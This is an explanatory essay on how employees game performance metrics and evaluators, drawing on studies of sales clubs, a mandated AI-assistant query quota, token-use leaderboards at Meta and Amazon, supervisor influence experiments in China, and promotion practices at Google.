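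Rewards other than money also have this effect. The vendor in Larkin's *Gold Star* paper admitted the top 10% of salespeople each year to a club, whose members got a gold star on their business cards, a mention in an email from the chief executive and a short holiday that cost at most $2,000. Some salespeople near the cutoff could close a deal before the end of the year to improve their chances, or delay it and earn a much larger commission. Larkin estimated from their choices that the average salesperson near the cutoff would give up about $27,000 to get in. He found no later benefit to members in sales, commissions or promotion. Men and long-serving salespeople valued the club more than women and newcomers did, so he attributed its appeal to a desire to compete rather than a drive for status. These salespeople were willing to give up a good deal of pay, but only to beat their colleagues,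 and the customer's needs still had little to do with the date of the sale.

### Two hundred questions a month

The windshield and software companies counted something that customers paid for, but companies that want their staff to use AI have often counted how much they use it. Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed account of what happens then in *When Less Is More*, because they could read what employees typed as well as count it.

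On 1 March 2025, a large Chinese medical-device company that researchers call MedTech gave its office, sales and research staff an AI assistant that could search the company's technical documents, customer records and regulatory files. A salesperson preparing to visit a hospital could use it to write a customer profile and sales pitch in about 10 minutes, compared with 40 to 60 by hand. But by the end of the month only 14.8% of employees had tried it.

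The chief executive's office then required all of these employees, about 5,000 people, to send the assistant at least 200 queries a month. Anyone who fell short would get a warning the first time and, if it kept happening, a fine of 200 yuan, about 2% of average monthly pay. The fine was fairly small, and by the end of June about four in ten employees had still never used the assistant.

Those who did use the assistant mostly aimed for the company's threshold of 200 queries a month. Of active employees' monthly totals, 12% were exactly 200 and 95% were no more than 220. If people had used the assistant only when it helped them, we would not expect their totals to cluster at the threshold. Use also rose sharply as the deadline approached, from about 3% of the month's queries on an ordinary working day in the first half of the month to 7 or 8% on each of the last few days.

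Gong and colleagues classed 31% of the queries as repeated or off-task. They counted a query as repeated if it exactly matched an earlier one by the same employee that month. To find off-task queries, they used a language model to classify each query in light of the employee's job, and its classifications closely matched those of human readers on a sample of 1,000. The true share of padding could be higher than 31%, because these tests would miss an employee who reworded an old question or asked a sensible question about a product she already knew well. Some exact repeats may have been honest attempts to get a better answer, though that would not explain why repeats clustered near the deadline.

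The mandate got people to try the assistant. The share of employees who had ever used it rose from 14.8% at the end of March to 46% a month later and 59% by the end of June. The rule began everywhere at once, so nobody can say how many of them would have tried it anyway, but a jump that large in the mandate's first month is unlikely to be a coincidence. One query doesn't make the assistant part of someone's work, but a company that only wanted people to try it could reasonably call the first month a success.

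### What happened when the target fell

Employees complained that 200 queries took too much time, and in July headquarters lowered the requirement to 100 without looking at how they used the assistant or what they asked it. It announced the change in a memo instead of a formal notice, and branches disagreed about whether the memo was binding. Of the 42 branches in the main analysis, 19 switched in July and eight more by December, while 15 enforced the old target through the end of the year.

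This muddle made it possible to estimate the effect of the cut. Suppose queries per employee fall by 40 in branches that have switched, but over the same months they also fall by 10 in branches that have not. The second group shows what would probably have happened without the cut, so the estimated effect is a fall of 30. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. Gong and colleagues apply it to every employee and month at once, with an equation that in words is:

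outcome = this employee's usual level + effect of this month + β × switched + chance

"Switched" is 1 if the employee's branch has adopted the lower target by that month and 0 otherwise. The first term removes lasting differences between people, and the second removes anything that affected the whole company, such as a holiday. β is then the effect of the lower target, provided that outcomes at the branches would otherwise have changed in parallel.

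There are good reasons to believe they would have. The two groups of branches followed similar trends before the change, and neither their staff nor their earlier use of the assistant predicted when a branch would switch. Employees in branches that had not yet switched also kept clustering near 200, so news of the lower target does not seem to have changed their behaviour.

The timing of the switch, however, cannot be treated as random. Before July, branches that never switched averaged 67 queries per employee, against 88 in those that did. With only 42 branches, a difference of that size could easily be chance, but it could also be real. Managers who acted promptly on a vague memo may also have been making other improvements at the same time, and similar trends before the switch would not rule that out.

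The lower target reduced use by about 29 queries per employee a month, or 30% of the average. Repeated and off-task queries accounted for 26 of the 29. The estimated fall in other work-related queries was fewer than three, and the data are compatible with anything from a loss of 14 to a gain of seven. So the company may have lost some useful queries, but far fewer useless ones remained. A simple comparison of behaviour under the two targets points the same way:

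| | Target of 200 | Target of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Active employees who sent exactly the target number | 12% | 11% |
| Active employees who exceeded the target by more than 10% | 5% | 25% |
| Queries that were repeated or off-task | 31% | 18% |

Employees still aimed for the number, then, but more of them had a reason to carry on after reaching it.

The average combines two different responses. Employees who had come close to 200 in at least one earlier month cut their use by about 59 queries, including 20 that had counted as work-related. Some of those 20 may have been padding that looked like work, or these employees may have given up some useful habits along with the useless ones. Everyone else sent about as many queries as before, but 13 fewer were repeated or off-task and 14 more were about their work.

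### Did sales really rise by 7%?

Monthly sales rose by 7% when the target fell, which is the most striking result but also the least certain. Gong and colleagues had individual sales figures for just over 500 employees in eight branches, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 1% to 14%. Leaving out any one branch does not change the estimate much, so no single branch is responsible for it.

The size of the effect is puzzling, because salespeople sent only about 30 fewer queries a month, which saves about an hour at a generous two minutes each. Gong and colleagues also report that each additional repeated or off-task query was associated with about 0.025% lower sales. At that rate, removing 28 of them, as the lower target did for salespeople, would raise sales by 0.7%, a tenth of the estimated gain.

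That calculation may miss something, such as salespeople losing their most valuable selling days to the rush before the deadline. Gong and colleagues mention this possibility but say their data cannot separate it from better use of the assistant or from time saved. Until somebody finds the mechanism, it seems safer to conclude that halving the target did not hurt sales than to expect a 7% gain from doing the same elsewhere.

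### Tokenmaxxing at Meta and Amazon

Technology companies have had a similar experience with tokens, the small units of text that an AI model reads and writes. Engineers call it "tokenmaxxing" when someone uses as many as possible to look productive.

The best-known case is a leaderboard at Meta called "Claudeonomics", after Anthropic's model Claude. The details come mostly from a report that the technology news site The Information published on 6 April 2026. According to that report, as quoted in The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, an employee set up the rankings on the company intranet using company data, and people competed for titles such as "Session Immortal" and "Token Legend". *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* (Munis, 2026) reports that the leaderboard tracked more than 85,000 employees and that the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, did not make the top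 250.

Meta employees used 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, and some left AI agents running for hours to raise their totals, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees compete for token consumption on an internal AI leaderboard*, which draws on the same report. Others reportedly told agents to make meaningless changes to code. The leaderboard disappeared two days after the report. A Meta spokesperson said the employee who built it had decided to remove it, according to Shopifreaks' *Meta’s Claudeonomics AI token leaderboard was taken down* (2026).

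The Meta reports show only that some people gamed the ranking, because nobody has published an estimate of how many of the 60 trillion tokens were padding. They did so for joke titles, which fits what Larkin found about gold stars. Token use was also an unusually poor measure. A high figure may go with a lot of good work, but the company pays for tokens, so ranking engineers by how many they use is rather like ranking salespeople by their travel expenses.

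Amazon also shut down an internal AI leaderboard because of tokenmaxxing. In October 2026 it revised its guidance for software engineers (Tilo, 2026, *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count*). The company now tells them to embrace AI but also to recognise when AI does not help (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing*). Amazon still regards token use, adoption and code activity as useful signals, but warns that turning them into targets may add cost or complexity (EconoTimes, 2026, *Amazon Reorients AI Metrics Around Customer and Business Outcomes*). It wants engineers to judge AI by results for customers, the business and the team.

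This is sensible advice, but it is hard to use a number as a signal without making it a target. If a manager considers an engineer's token count when rating her, the count is a performance measure, whatever its official label, and the engineer has a reason to raise it. A manager who ignores the count has to work out what the engineer contributed to those results, and companies wanted a number because that is hard to do.

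### Why windshields were different

Measuring output instead of activity, as is commonly advised, is not enough, though it would have prevented Meta's leaderboard. The software vendor measured output as revenue from signed contracts, which is about as close to value as a salesperson's number can get, and it still lost 6 to 8% of that revenue.

A better test is how much an employee loses by raising the number without doing anything useful. An installer who rushed a windshield could lose the time he had saved and have to pay for a pane of glass. The salesperson in the earlier example gave away $50,000 with her discount, but at a commission rate of 24% she lost only $12,000 of that herself, and the better timing was worth far more to her. An employee at MedTech could repeat an old question in seconds. At Wells Fargo, staff opened accounts that customers had not asked for, and much of the harm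 fell on people outside the company.

Employees' behavior also depends on how the reward rises with output. Once an installer had passed the guarantee, each further window earned him about the same, so he gained nothing by moving a job from one week to another. A threshold instead makes people who are just short of it push to reach it. Kuhn and Yu's evidence from shops suggests that this push can be worth having when it consists of real selling. It is much less attractive when employees can reach the threshold with discounts or repeated questions.

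Companies can also correct a measure after introducing it. MedTech had the full text of every query and could have discovered the padding within weeks by reading a few hundred. It changed course only because employees complained about the time, and they might not have complained if the rule had been quick and easy to game.

If the online shop paid its engineers for closed repair tickets, it could borrow Safelite's rule and make anyone whose repair failed fix it again before earning more points. That would discourage careless work. But an engineer could still split one repair into five tickets, since all five would pass, and the rule would give engineers no reason to look for unreported faults. To deal with either problem, the shop would need someone who understands the code to decide what each repair was worth.

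## What do employees do when a manager's judgement decides the reward?

Managers who understand the code can see much that they would miss by counting repair tickets. They can also allow for bad luck and change their priorities mid-year without rewriting a formula. In many jobs there is nothing useful to count. For example, some of the young Chinese civil servants in *Subjective Performance Evaluation, Influence Activities, and Bureaucratic Work Behavior* (de Janvry, He and colleagues, 2023) taught art, music or the lowest grades in township schools. No school-wide exam covered those classes, so nobody could have judged the teachers by test scores.

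An employee can influence a manager's opinion in ways that she cannot influence a count of her output. She can volunteer for the manager's favourite project, describe her own work well, or be pleasant company. Economists call these influence activities, meaning effort spent on improving an evaluator's opinion instead of on the organisation's goals. The term covers flattery, but also real work that an employee chooses because her evaluator will notice it.

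### Why executives cannot promise to ignore lobbying

Much of the theory comes from the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts. Their chapter in *Perspectives on Positive Political Economy* (Alt and Shepsle, 1990) starts from an old puzzle about why one giant firm does not produce everything. Such a firm should apparently never do worse than separate companies, because it could leave its divisions alone when they were doing well and step in only when it could improve matters. They answer that when someone has the authority to step in, other people have a reason to try to persuade that person.

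Executives rely on employees for information, but the employees who know most about a decision are often the ones whose budgets or jobs depend on it, which gives them a reason to leave things out. These employees may also spend working time finding out what is on the agenda and how it could affect them.

Milgrom and Roberts explain why employees would not believe an executive who announced that she will ignore all lobbying. Suppose the head of engineering at the online shop promises to promote whoever does the most useful work this year. By the end of the year, her choice can no longer affect that work. She now wants whoever would be best in the senior job, so she will be tempted to promote Ana over Ruth if Ana is better qualified for it, even though Ruth did more. The engineers can foresee this, so they spend part of the year improving their credentials. This can happen even if the head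 of engineering is neither vain nor corrupt, because she is making sensible use of what she knows when she chooses.

A company can reduce the lobbying by restricting who may speak to the decision-maker, or by limiting which decisions she can make. Milgrom (1988), in *Employment Contracts, Influence Activities, and Efficient Organization Design*, argues that an efficient organisation limits discretion especially where a decision matters a lot to employees but little to the organisation. According to Milgrom and Roberts, large Japanese firms promoted mainly by seniority and paid people of the same age similarly. Their employees had little to gain from slanting what they told their superiors, so the firms could safely consult them widely.

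These defences have drawbacks too. Promotion by seniority puts some less qualified people into important jobs, and an executive who refuses to listen to interested parties will miss some accurate information. At the online shop, the engineers who look after the checkout page have the most to gain from convincing the head of engineering that it needs repair, but they also know the most about it.

Milgrom and Roberts illustrate the theory with Tenneco, then America's largest conglomerate, which bought the Houston Oil and Minerals Corporation in 1980 and decided to run it as an independent subsidiary. Within a year, 34% of Houston's managers and 25% of its exploration staff had left. Houston had paid large bonuses to key people, but a Tenneco executive said the company had to apply the same standard of pay to everyone. Employees in other divisions may have wanted similar bonuses, which would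 have made it hard to keep an exception for Houston. But Milgrom and Roberts say the executives may simply have seen a chance to cut wages, and we cannot tell from the case which explanation is right.

### An experiment with two supervisors

Influence activities are hard to observe because people hide them, and because someone who makes tea for the boss may just be friendly. De Janvry and colleagues addressed this by changing whom employees stood to gain by pleasing.

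The researchers worked with two Chinese provinces that hire college graduates on two-year contracts as clerks, teachers and nurses in rural townships. Most of these graduates badly want the permanent government job that may follow, and a supervisor's evaluation helps decide who gets one. Each graduate has two supervisors of equal rank, a Communist Party leader and an administrative leader, and both give her work. Normally the government tells her at the start which of them will evaluate her.

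In September 2017 the researchers assigned all 3,785 graduates in the two provinces to one of two schemes. In both, chance decided which of a graduate's two supervisors would be the evaluator. Two-thirds of the graduates learned who this was at the beginning of the year. The remaining third learned only that each supervisor had an even chance of being the evaluator. The researchers told the supervisors nothing about their roles. In June 2018 they asked both supervisors, and up to five colleagues in the same office, to rate each graduate.

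Hiding which supervisor will evaluate a graduate should affect how she spends her time. Suppose an hour of work that both supervisors value raises the rating either would give her by 2 points, while an hour on the party leader's own project raises his rating of her by 3 points and doesn't affect the other supervisor's. If she knows the party leader will evaluate her, she gains more by working on his project. If either supervisor is equally likely to evaluate her, an hour on his project is worth only 1.5 points on average, so she gains more from the work they both value.

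### Ratings from the supervisor who counted

Since chance picked the evaluator, the two supervisors should have given similar ratings on average unless the graduates treated them differently. When graduates knew the evaluator's name, he rated them about 0.16 points higher than the other supervisor did on a scale from 1 to 7, which is what we would see if one graduate in six got an extra point from him. Making one supervisor the evaluator instead of the other therefore moved the gap between their ratings by about twice as much (0.31 points, or 0.24 standard deviations), because one gained the lead and the other lost it. VoxDev's *Subjective evaluation and bureaucratic performance* (2022), a summary of an earlier version of the study, gives a lead of 0.22 points. When graduates did not know the name, the evaluator had no detectable lead.

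About two-thirds of the supervisors in the open scheme did not know they were the evaluator until they had finished rating, and the gap was almost the same whether or not they knew. So the gap probably did not arise because supervisors who knew their role became kinder or more attentive. Evaluators also gave out no more tasks than their counterparts did, and were no more familiar with the graduates' work.

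The graduates' own answers suggest what they were doing differently. Those who knew the evaluator's name:

- attributed about 3 percentage points more of their tasks to a supervisor if he was the evaluator
- were 7 points more likely to say that he guided their most important task
- reported more improvement in the parts of the job that he considered important, by about an eighth of a standard deviation

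None of these patterns appeared when the evaluator's name was secret. Evaluators did not report giving out more work, so the graduates were probably paying more attention to the tasks their evaluator was already giving them. The evidence on tasks is weaker than the evidence on ratings, because it comes from the graduates' own reports and the three results are only borderline significant when taken together.

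The evidence on flattery and favours is even more indirect. De Janvry and colleagues had heard of graduates who picked up an evaluator's children from school or did his chores, but they could not count such favours. When they asked graduates what had been hardest about the job, about 15% named their relationship with their supervisors. The share was 3 percentage points lower among those who did not know which supervisor would evaluate them.

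Favouritism towards people from the same county also depended on whether the graduate knew who the evaluator was. Evaluators rated graduates from their own home county 0.19 points higher in the open scheme, but not in the secret one. Graduates probably found it easier to win over somebody from the same place, and tried only when they knew it would count. If evaluators had just liked people from home, they would have favoured them in both schemes.

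### What hiding the name did to the work

Graduates who did not know their evaluator did better work by several measures.

| | Average for all graduates | Change when the name was secret |
|---|---|---|
| Colleagues' rating (1 to 7) | 5.23 | +0.22 |
| Colleagues who would recommend a permanent job | 87% | +3.5 points |
| Evaluator's rating (1 to 7) | 5.19 | +0.05 |
| Other supervisor's rating (1 to 7) | 5.11 | +0.22 |
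| Monthly pay, in yuan | 2,104 | +49 |

All of these changes except the one in the evaluator's rating are too large to be easily explained by chance. De Janvry et al. compare the improvement in colleagues' ratings to the difference between graduates of four-year and three-year colleges.

Colleagues rated the graduates generously. On average, 71% of them placed the graduate they were rating in the top tenth of the office. But they answered anonymously, had nothing to gain, and were equally free to be generous under both schemes. The pay figures support their ratings, because basic pay is fixed and bonuses depend on things like attendance and overtime. Nurses earned 116 yuan a month more when the name was secret, equivalent to nearly six extra night shifts. However, that estimate is based on only 193 nurses, and the data don't quite rule out there being no difference.

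Graduates in the secret scheme might have flattered both supervisors instead of working harder. Flattery could explain the supervisors' ratings, but it would not have impressed colleagues or earned anyone an overtime bonus. Nearly a quarter of the graduates dropped out of the study, mostly because they or their supervisors changed jobs, but they were no more likely to drop out under one scheme than the other.

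Evaluators, whose ratings were the ones that counted, gave much the same ratings whether or not graduates knew who would evaluate them. So the gap between the two supervisors' ratings in the open scheme came mostly from the other supervisor, who gave lower ratings when graduates knew that his opinion would not count. Graduates were 1.4 percentage points more likely to get a permanent job in the secret scheme, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Graduates in the open scheme may have overestimated how much pleasing the evaluator would help them, or pleasing the evaluator may have been an easier way to earn the same rating.

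It would have been risky for a graduate to ignore an evaluator whose name she knew. Each extra point in his rating was associated with a chance of a permanent job about 7 percentage points higher, while the other supervisor's rating predicted almost nothing. Graduates in the secret scheme did not ignore their evaluator either, since they worked for both supervisors because either might be the evaluator.

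### Would office workers in a company do the same?

De Janvry and colleagues think their results could apply to companies that pair two leaders, such as a chief executive and a chief operating officer. Most employees, though, have one manager, and everybody knows who it is. If the stakes were similar, the incentive to please that manager should be at least as strong as in the open scheme. But the stakes are lower for many employees. A graduate competes for a permanent government job once, whereas an engineer at Meta who misses a top rating can try again in six months.

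It is also less clear that this behaviour does harm in a company. The two township supervisors had equal rank, so a graduate who neglected one of them was neglecting work that her employer wanted. An engineer's manager is supposed to pass on the company's priorities, and if he does so faithfully, an engineer who works on whatever he considers important is just doing the job. The harm comes from work that the manager wants for reasons other than its value, such as a panel that will look good on stage.

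Calibration gives an engineer some reason to care about the opinions of managers other than her own. In the townships, both supervisors could watch the graduate at work, so doing useful things was a good way to impress whichever one turned out to be the evaluator. But managers in a calibration meeting mostly know what the engineer's own manager tells them, so she may impress them more by presenting at a company meeting than by fixing the checkout. De Janvry and colleagues warn that hiding which supervisor is the evaluator might not help where one is a much better judge of the work than the other.

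### Who gets the credit for shared work?

Even an attentive manager often has to guess who contributed what to a joint project. Ginger Zhe Jin, Benjamin Jones, Susan Feng Lu and Brian Uzzi studied similar guesses in science by looking at whom other scientists blame when a journal retracts a team's paper. Eminent members take most of the credit for a team's success, but the lesser-known members suffered most from a retraction. Other scientists cited their earlier papers substantially less afterwards, while the eminent members' earlier work lost few citations. Kellogg Insight's *When Teams Mess Up, Who Takes the Fall?* (2019) calls this a double standard.

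Each guess may be reasonable on its own. Suppose that a well-known engineer makes a serious mistake in 1 project out of 100 and a newcomer in 10 out of 100, and that a project they share fails because one of them made a mistake. The odds are then 11 to 1 that it was the newcomer. If the well-known engineer is also the more likely source of brilliant ideas, colleagues who reason the same way will credit her when a project succeeds. As a result, shared projects can hardly change anyone's reputation. Even when the well-known engineer made the mistake, her colleagues blame the newcomer and trust the engineer as much as before on the next project.

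Companies may be somewhat better than scientific journals at judging who contributed what, because a manager can ask the people involved. But he then has to rely on their answers, and they all have an interest in what he concludes. If an employee doesn't care about credit and so never mentions her part in a shared success, the manager has to infer it from reputation or from her colleagues' accounts.

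### Credit flows up and blame flows down

The American sociologist Robert Jackall argued that rank also affects who gets the credit. For *Moral Mazes* (Jackall, 1988), he interviewed managers at two industrial firms and a large public relations agency about how they thought their world worked. A former vice-president of a large firm said that what is right in a corporation is "what the guy above you wants from you".

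In Jackall's account, bosses take over their subordinates' ideas and expect them to be good sports about it. A boss may hand some of the credit back, or give it to someone who had nothing to do with the success. Bosses also pass responsibility for the details down the hierarchy. One executive explained that he avoided telling people exactly how to reach an objective, because he would then share responsibility for the result and could not reprimand them if they failed.

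Blame also depends on timing. *Moral Mazes Redux* (Jackall, 2009) says that few bureaucracies formally track who made which mistake, so managers on the way up can "outrun their mistakes". One of its examples is managers who skimp on maintenance to improve short-term results and rarely have to answer for it when major equipment fails. Suppose a plant manager saves $1 million a year this way and is promoted after two good years. A year later, the main machine breaks down at a cost of $5 million. His successor has to explain the breakdown, and he may by now be senior enough to decide whether she keeps her job. A vice-president at the online shop who puts off the checkout repair and soon moves on could benefit in the same way.

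Jackall's fieldwork shows how this can happen, but not how often it does. His main evidence comes from a chemical company, a textile company and the public relations agency, which he studied in the 1980s. He also gathered material at 36 other corporations that eventually refused him full access, and the few that agreed may not have been typical. He also studied 18 whistleblowers, who had more reason than most to think badly of their employers. Managers' sense that success was arbitrary is useful evidence about morale, but someone who has missed a promotion may prefer that explanation to one that reflects badly on them. A better test would follow many managers from job to job and record what happened to the departments they left.

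The firms Jackall studied were also strongly hierarchical, and nearly all their managers were men who had often risen through the same divisions together. In an interview with Laroche (2006), Jackall acknowledged that he had not done extensive fieldwork in newly decentralised companies, but after talking to people who worked in them, he suspected that personal ties mattered even more there.

He also told Laroche that big corporations have no tracking system for credit or blame, "none whatsoever". This is too sweeping for a software company today, where the code's version history shows who changed each line and when. That history would help an engineer whose boss claimed credit for her repair to the checkout. It would be less useful for explaining why the page stayed broken for a year, because it does not record which manager turned down her request to fix it.

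## Do high-profile projects win promotion over more useful work?

The recommendation panel could help the engineer's career even if the shop paid no bonus for it, because managers and future employers will judge her ability by her projects. In the early 1980s Bengt Holmstrom, who later developed the multitasking model with Milgrom, worked out how these career concerns affect effort. Suppose an engineer's output is the sum of her ability and her effort, and her manager sees only the total. Her ability contributes 8 units, and like everyone else she adds 2 units of effort to impress him. He knows that people do this, so he subtracts 2 from her total of 10 and correctly puts her ability at 8. The extra effort doesn't mislead him, but if she drops it, he sees 8, subtracts the usual 2 and concludes that her ability is 6.

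The company gains from this as long as the extra effort is useful. But many engineers also have some say in what they work on, and the project that reveals the most about an engineer's ability may not be the one that adds the most value.

### Scarce and plentiful promotions

*Incentive Design for Talent Discovery* (Madsen, Williams and Skrzypacz, 2022) models a company whose employees choose between a safe project and a risky one. The safe project produces the same moderate result whoever does it, so the company learns nothing about ability from it. The risky project succeeds or fails, and able people succeed more often. Nobody knows in advance who is able, but each employee knows how promising her risky project is. When the company fills senior jobs, it first promotes people who succeeded at a risky project, then people who chose the safe one, and finally people who failed.

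Suppose 100 engineers at the online shop each choose between a launch, which has a 60% chance of success, and a repair, which always works. The shop has 5 promotions to give. If everyone does repairs, each engineer has a 5% chance of promotion. An engineer who switches to a launch raises her chance to 60%, because success would put her ahead of everyone else. The others therefore switch too. About 60 of them succeed and compete for the 5 promotions, and anyone still doing repairs has no chance.

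Now suppose the shop has 90 promotions to give, as a fast-growing company might for its junior staff. If everyone does repairs, each person has a 90% chance of promotion, and switching to a launch would cut that to 60%, so they all do repairs.

The engineers' choices do not depend on what the projects are worth. If a successful launch adds $100,000 and a failed one adds nothing, a launch is worth $60,000 on average. The shop with 5 promotions gets too many launches if a repair is worth $80,000, and the shop with 90 gets too few if a repair is worth $50,000. In the full model, some launches are more promising than others, so when the number of promotions is between these extremes, only the engineers with the most promising launches attempt them. Madsen and colleagues prove that employees generally take too many risks when promotions are scarce and too few when they are plentiful.

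They conclude that slow-growing companies should reward people who take on routine or unglamorous tasks, and that fast-growing ones should reward people whose risky projects failed. A slow-growing company could pay a bonus for repairs, or promote some of the people who did them ahead of people whose launches succeeded. Promotion is the stronger incentive because it makes repairs more attractive and launches less attractive. But it also puts less able people in senior jobs, so a bonus is usually better when the company only needs to change a few engineers' minds.

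### A laboratory test

Katok and Siemsen (2011), in *Why Genius Leads to Adversity*, tested a related theory on 192 participants at the University of Cologne. Half played managers and half played employees. The experimenters made each employee either more or less capable, and she knew her type but the manager did not. She chose between an easy option and a hard one, and the computer drew success or failure with odds that depended on her type. The manager saw the result and the odds for the option she had chosen, then paid her based on how likely he thought she was to be the more capable type.

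In one version, more capable employees succeeded 94% of the time at the easy option and 69% at the hard one. Less capable employees succeeded 72% and 30% of the time. A manager who starts at even odds and reasons correctly should put the chance that an employee is capable at 57% after a success at the easy option and 70% after a success at the hard one. When failures are included, the manager's estimate for a capable employee will average about 54% if she chooses the easy option and 58% if she chooses the hard one, even though she is about five times as likely to fail at the hard one.

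Less capable employees can have a different reason to choose a hard task, since failing at it is less embarrassing. In another version, failure at the easy task should lower the manager's estimate to 21%, but failure at the hard one only to 39%.

The participants did respond to these incentives. In a comparison group where managers paid for the likelihood of success, the more capable employees succeeded 89% of the time and the less capable 58%. When pay depended on a reputation for ability, these figures fell to 83% and 44%, an average loss of 10 percentage points. Katok and Siemsen then tried two remedies, a small bonus for success and showing managers the option the employee had turned down. Both raised the less capable group's success rate to just over 50%, but neither helped the more capable group. Managers who could see both options also paid somewhat more to employees who chose the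 hard one, apparently taking the choice as a sign of ability.

The experiment is good evidence that people will choose a harder task to look capable. It is much weaker evidence about the harm to a company, because the harder task always had a lower chance of success and never a larger payoff. In a real company, the harder project might be worth more if it succeeded.

### Technologies that look good on a CV

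The engineer may also choose projects that appeal to future employers. She could repair the checkout within the shop's existing code, or rewrite it in a framework that many companies are hiring for. The rewrite takes months and may introduce new faults, but the experience could help her get another job. Engineers call this résumé-driven development. The shop cannot stop it just by reforming its own promotions, because the reward comes from other employers.

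Katok and Siemsen present their research partly as an explanation of why research and development staff choose needlessly sophisticated designs. Their laboratory work is better evidence of the motive than of the behaviour, since no participant chose a technology or wrote a CV. Surveys of developers may not reveal why they chose a tool. A developer who says that fashionable tools make her more employable may still choose tools on their merits, and one who picked a tool for her CV may sincerely believe that it was the best for the job. The company may also benefit from a new framework if it can more easily hire people who already know it. Estimating the cost would require comparing similar projects built with fashionable and established tools, including several years of maintenance.

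### Promotion by committee at Google

The best-known complaints about project choice come from Google, where committees decided promotions for years. Michael Lynch, a software developer who left in 2018, describes the process in *Why I Quit Google to Work for Myself*. His manager had no vote on his promotion. Lynch had to assemble a packet of design documents, recommendations from teammates and short essays on why his work deserved promotion. A small committee of senior engineers and managers who had never heard of him then judged it alongside a handful of other packets.

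A committee avoids some of the problems of having a single evaluator. An engineer gains less by flattering her manager if he has no vote on her promotion. Lynch at first liked the idea that strangers would be free of favouritism, but strangers know only what they read in the packet.

In his first two years, Lynch was mainly responsible for an old data-processing system that often failed silently or produced wrong results. He fixed dozens of bugs, wrote tests to keep them from returning, and updated documentation that had been neglected since the system's original design. The few available numbers got worse. The bug count rose because he was finding bugs, and recorded failures rose because he made the system stop on bad data instead of passing it on. Developers spent far less time on repairs, but nobody measured this. He had also put his own projects on hold, sometimes for months, to help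 a teammate whose launch was at risk, and he thought this made his work look unimportant. The promotion committee decided that he had not shown he could handle technical complexity, and that it could not see his impact on Google.

The repairs did not stop him from getting a high performance rating around this time ("Strongly Exceeds Expectations") and the bonus that went with it, but they did not get him promoted.

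Lynch first kept doing the same kind of work but recorded it better. His team was receiving a lot of false alarms by email. He would once have simply fixed them, but now he saw that he should measure them first, so that he could show the committee a graph of them falling. He also got a project that seemed likely to win him promotion, because it used machine learning, which was fashionable at Google, and required him to lead a junior developer.

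After a few months he went further and did only what would help his case. He ignored bugs that did not threaten his launch, got out of maintenance work and stopped interviewing job candidates. His next rating was "Superb", which about 5% of employees received. The committee agreed that he had worked at a senior level for the past six months but still refused to promote him because that was too short a record.

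This evidence is unusually direct because one engineer tried both approaches under the same system. He had also gained experience in the meantime, which may explain some of the committee's better opinion of him. Management kept cancelling or reassigning his projects, so he seems to have impressed the committee without launching anything. He had, however, changed the kind of work he did and how he presented it.

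Zach Lloyd, who led Google Sheets and later founded the software company Warp, saw similar pressure as a manager. In Warp's *The Google Incentive Mismatch*, he recalls that users wanted ordinary features, such as selecting separate groups of cells or inserting a range of cells, often where Sheets lagged behind Excel. His engineers wanted to polish the product, but they also wanted to be promoted, so the team postponed these requests in favour of projects that would look better to a promotion committee. Some engineers wrote design documents for features they had already built, purely to explain them to the committee. Projects also had more "leads" than they needed, because leading one counted towards promotion.

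### Do people launch a product and then abandon it?

Lloyd's broader complaint, common among Google's critics, is that managers create new products that compete with one another while existing ones languish or close, because launching something is one of the best ways to get promoted.

Career concerns could produce this pattern. A manager who launches a product successfully has shown what he can do. His superiors learn little more about him if he then runs it well for five years, and they may think less of him if something goes wrong. He may do better to move on to another launch, much as the managers in Jackall's account moved up before their neglected equipment broke down.

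But a company that tries many ideas will close many products because they failed, and executives may end a project that its developers want to finish. Lynch had strong reason to complete a launch, but his manager at Google reassigned him midway through a project three times in six months, and management later moved his whole team's projects to India. Users of a neglected product usually cannot tell whether its makers left to get promoted or because management told them to.

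*Reflecting on 18 Years at Google* (2025) quotes Ian Hickson, who left the company after 18 years, as saying that its decisions shifted from benefiting users to benefiting Google, and then to benefiting "whoever was making the decision". That fits Lloyd's complaint. But in the passage quoted in Daring Fireball's *Ian Hickson* (2023), Hickson blames a lack of vision from the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and the spread of inept middle managers. If he is right, a new promotion system would do little for users unless the leadership also changed.

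The evidence also comes from fewer independent sources than it seems to. *Making the bug fixes count* (Alves, 2023) calls promotion at large technology companies broken and supports this by quoting an unnamed team lead at Google, but the words are Lloyd's. João Alves, a head of engineering at Adevinta, has never worked at one of the largest technology firms. He has seen other companies model their promotions on those firms' practices, and he met disengaged engineers there who found the process obscure.

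Alves also describes how a manager can win promotion for people who do less visible work. The manager makes the case to peers well before the calibration meeting, because senior leaders may not want to promote someone for anything except a big release.

### What Google changed in 2022

Google replaced its review system in May 2022, mainly to save time and improve morale, according to Krouse and Efrati in *Google Overhauls Performance Review System After Employee Criticism*. Berger (2022), in *Googlers hated their performance review process*, reports that only 53% of staff in a survey had considered the old twice-yearly reviews "time well spent". The new system, Googler Reviews and Development (GRAD), rates employees once a year, but Google kept two rounds of promotions a year. The five ratings run from "not enough impact" to "transformative impact", and most employees were expected to receive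 the middle one, "significant impact".

Google's managers now mostly decide promotions, in place of a group of managers and peers, according to Ryan in *Google rethinks employee reviews and promotions process*. Of the changes, this is the most likely to affect which projects employees choose. The human resources association SHRM reports that managers can complete a form on whether an employee has shown the skills for promotion, and that Google no longer expects the employee to be doing next-level work already. These rules might have helped Lynch, whose manager had long thought him capable of senior work. They should help anyone whose manager understands a repair that a committee of strangers would not. But they also give engineers more reason to work on whatever their manager wants to show off, as the Chinese graduates did when they knew which supervisor would evaluate them.

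Google has since changed its ratings and the pay attached to them. After the reform, executives told staff to expect up to 6% of employees in a low category, compared with 2% before, and 22% in the top two categories, compared with 27%, according to TechRadar's *Google is overhauling its employee performance systems*. In 2025 the company instead made high ratings available to more people and attached larger bonuses and share awards to them, starting with that year's reviews, according to NDTV's *Google Revamps Salary Structure Incentivising Top Performers But There's A Catch*.

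According to an internal memo quoted by HR Grapevine (2025), Google gave managers more money for high performers within the "significant impact" rating and funded it by slightly reducing the standard bonus and share multipliers for everyone rated "significant" or "moderate". An engineer who does useful work and settles for an ordinary rating therefore gives up slightly more in bonus and shares than before.

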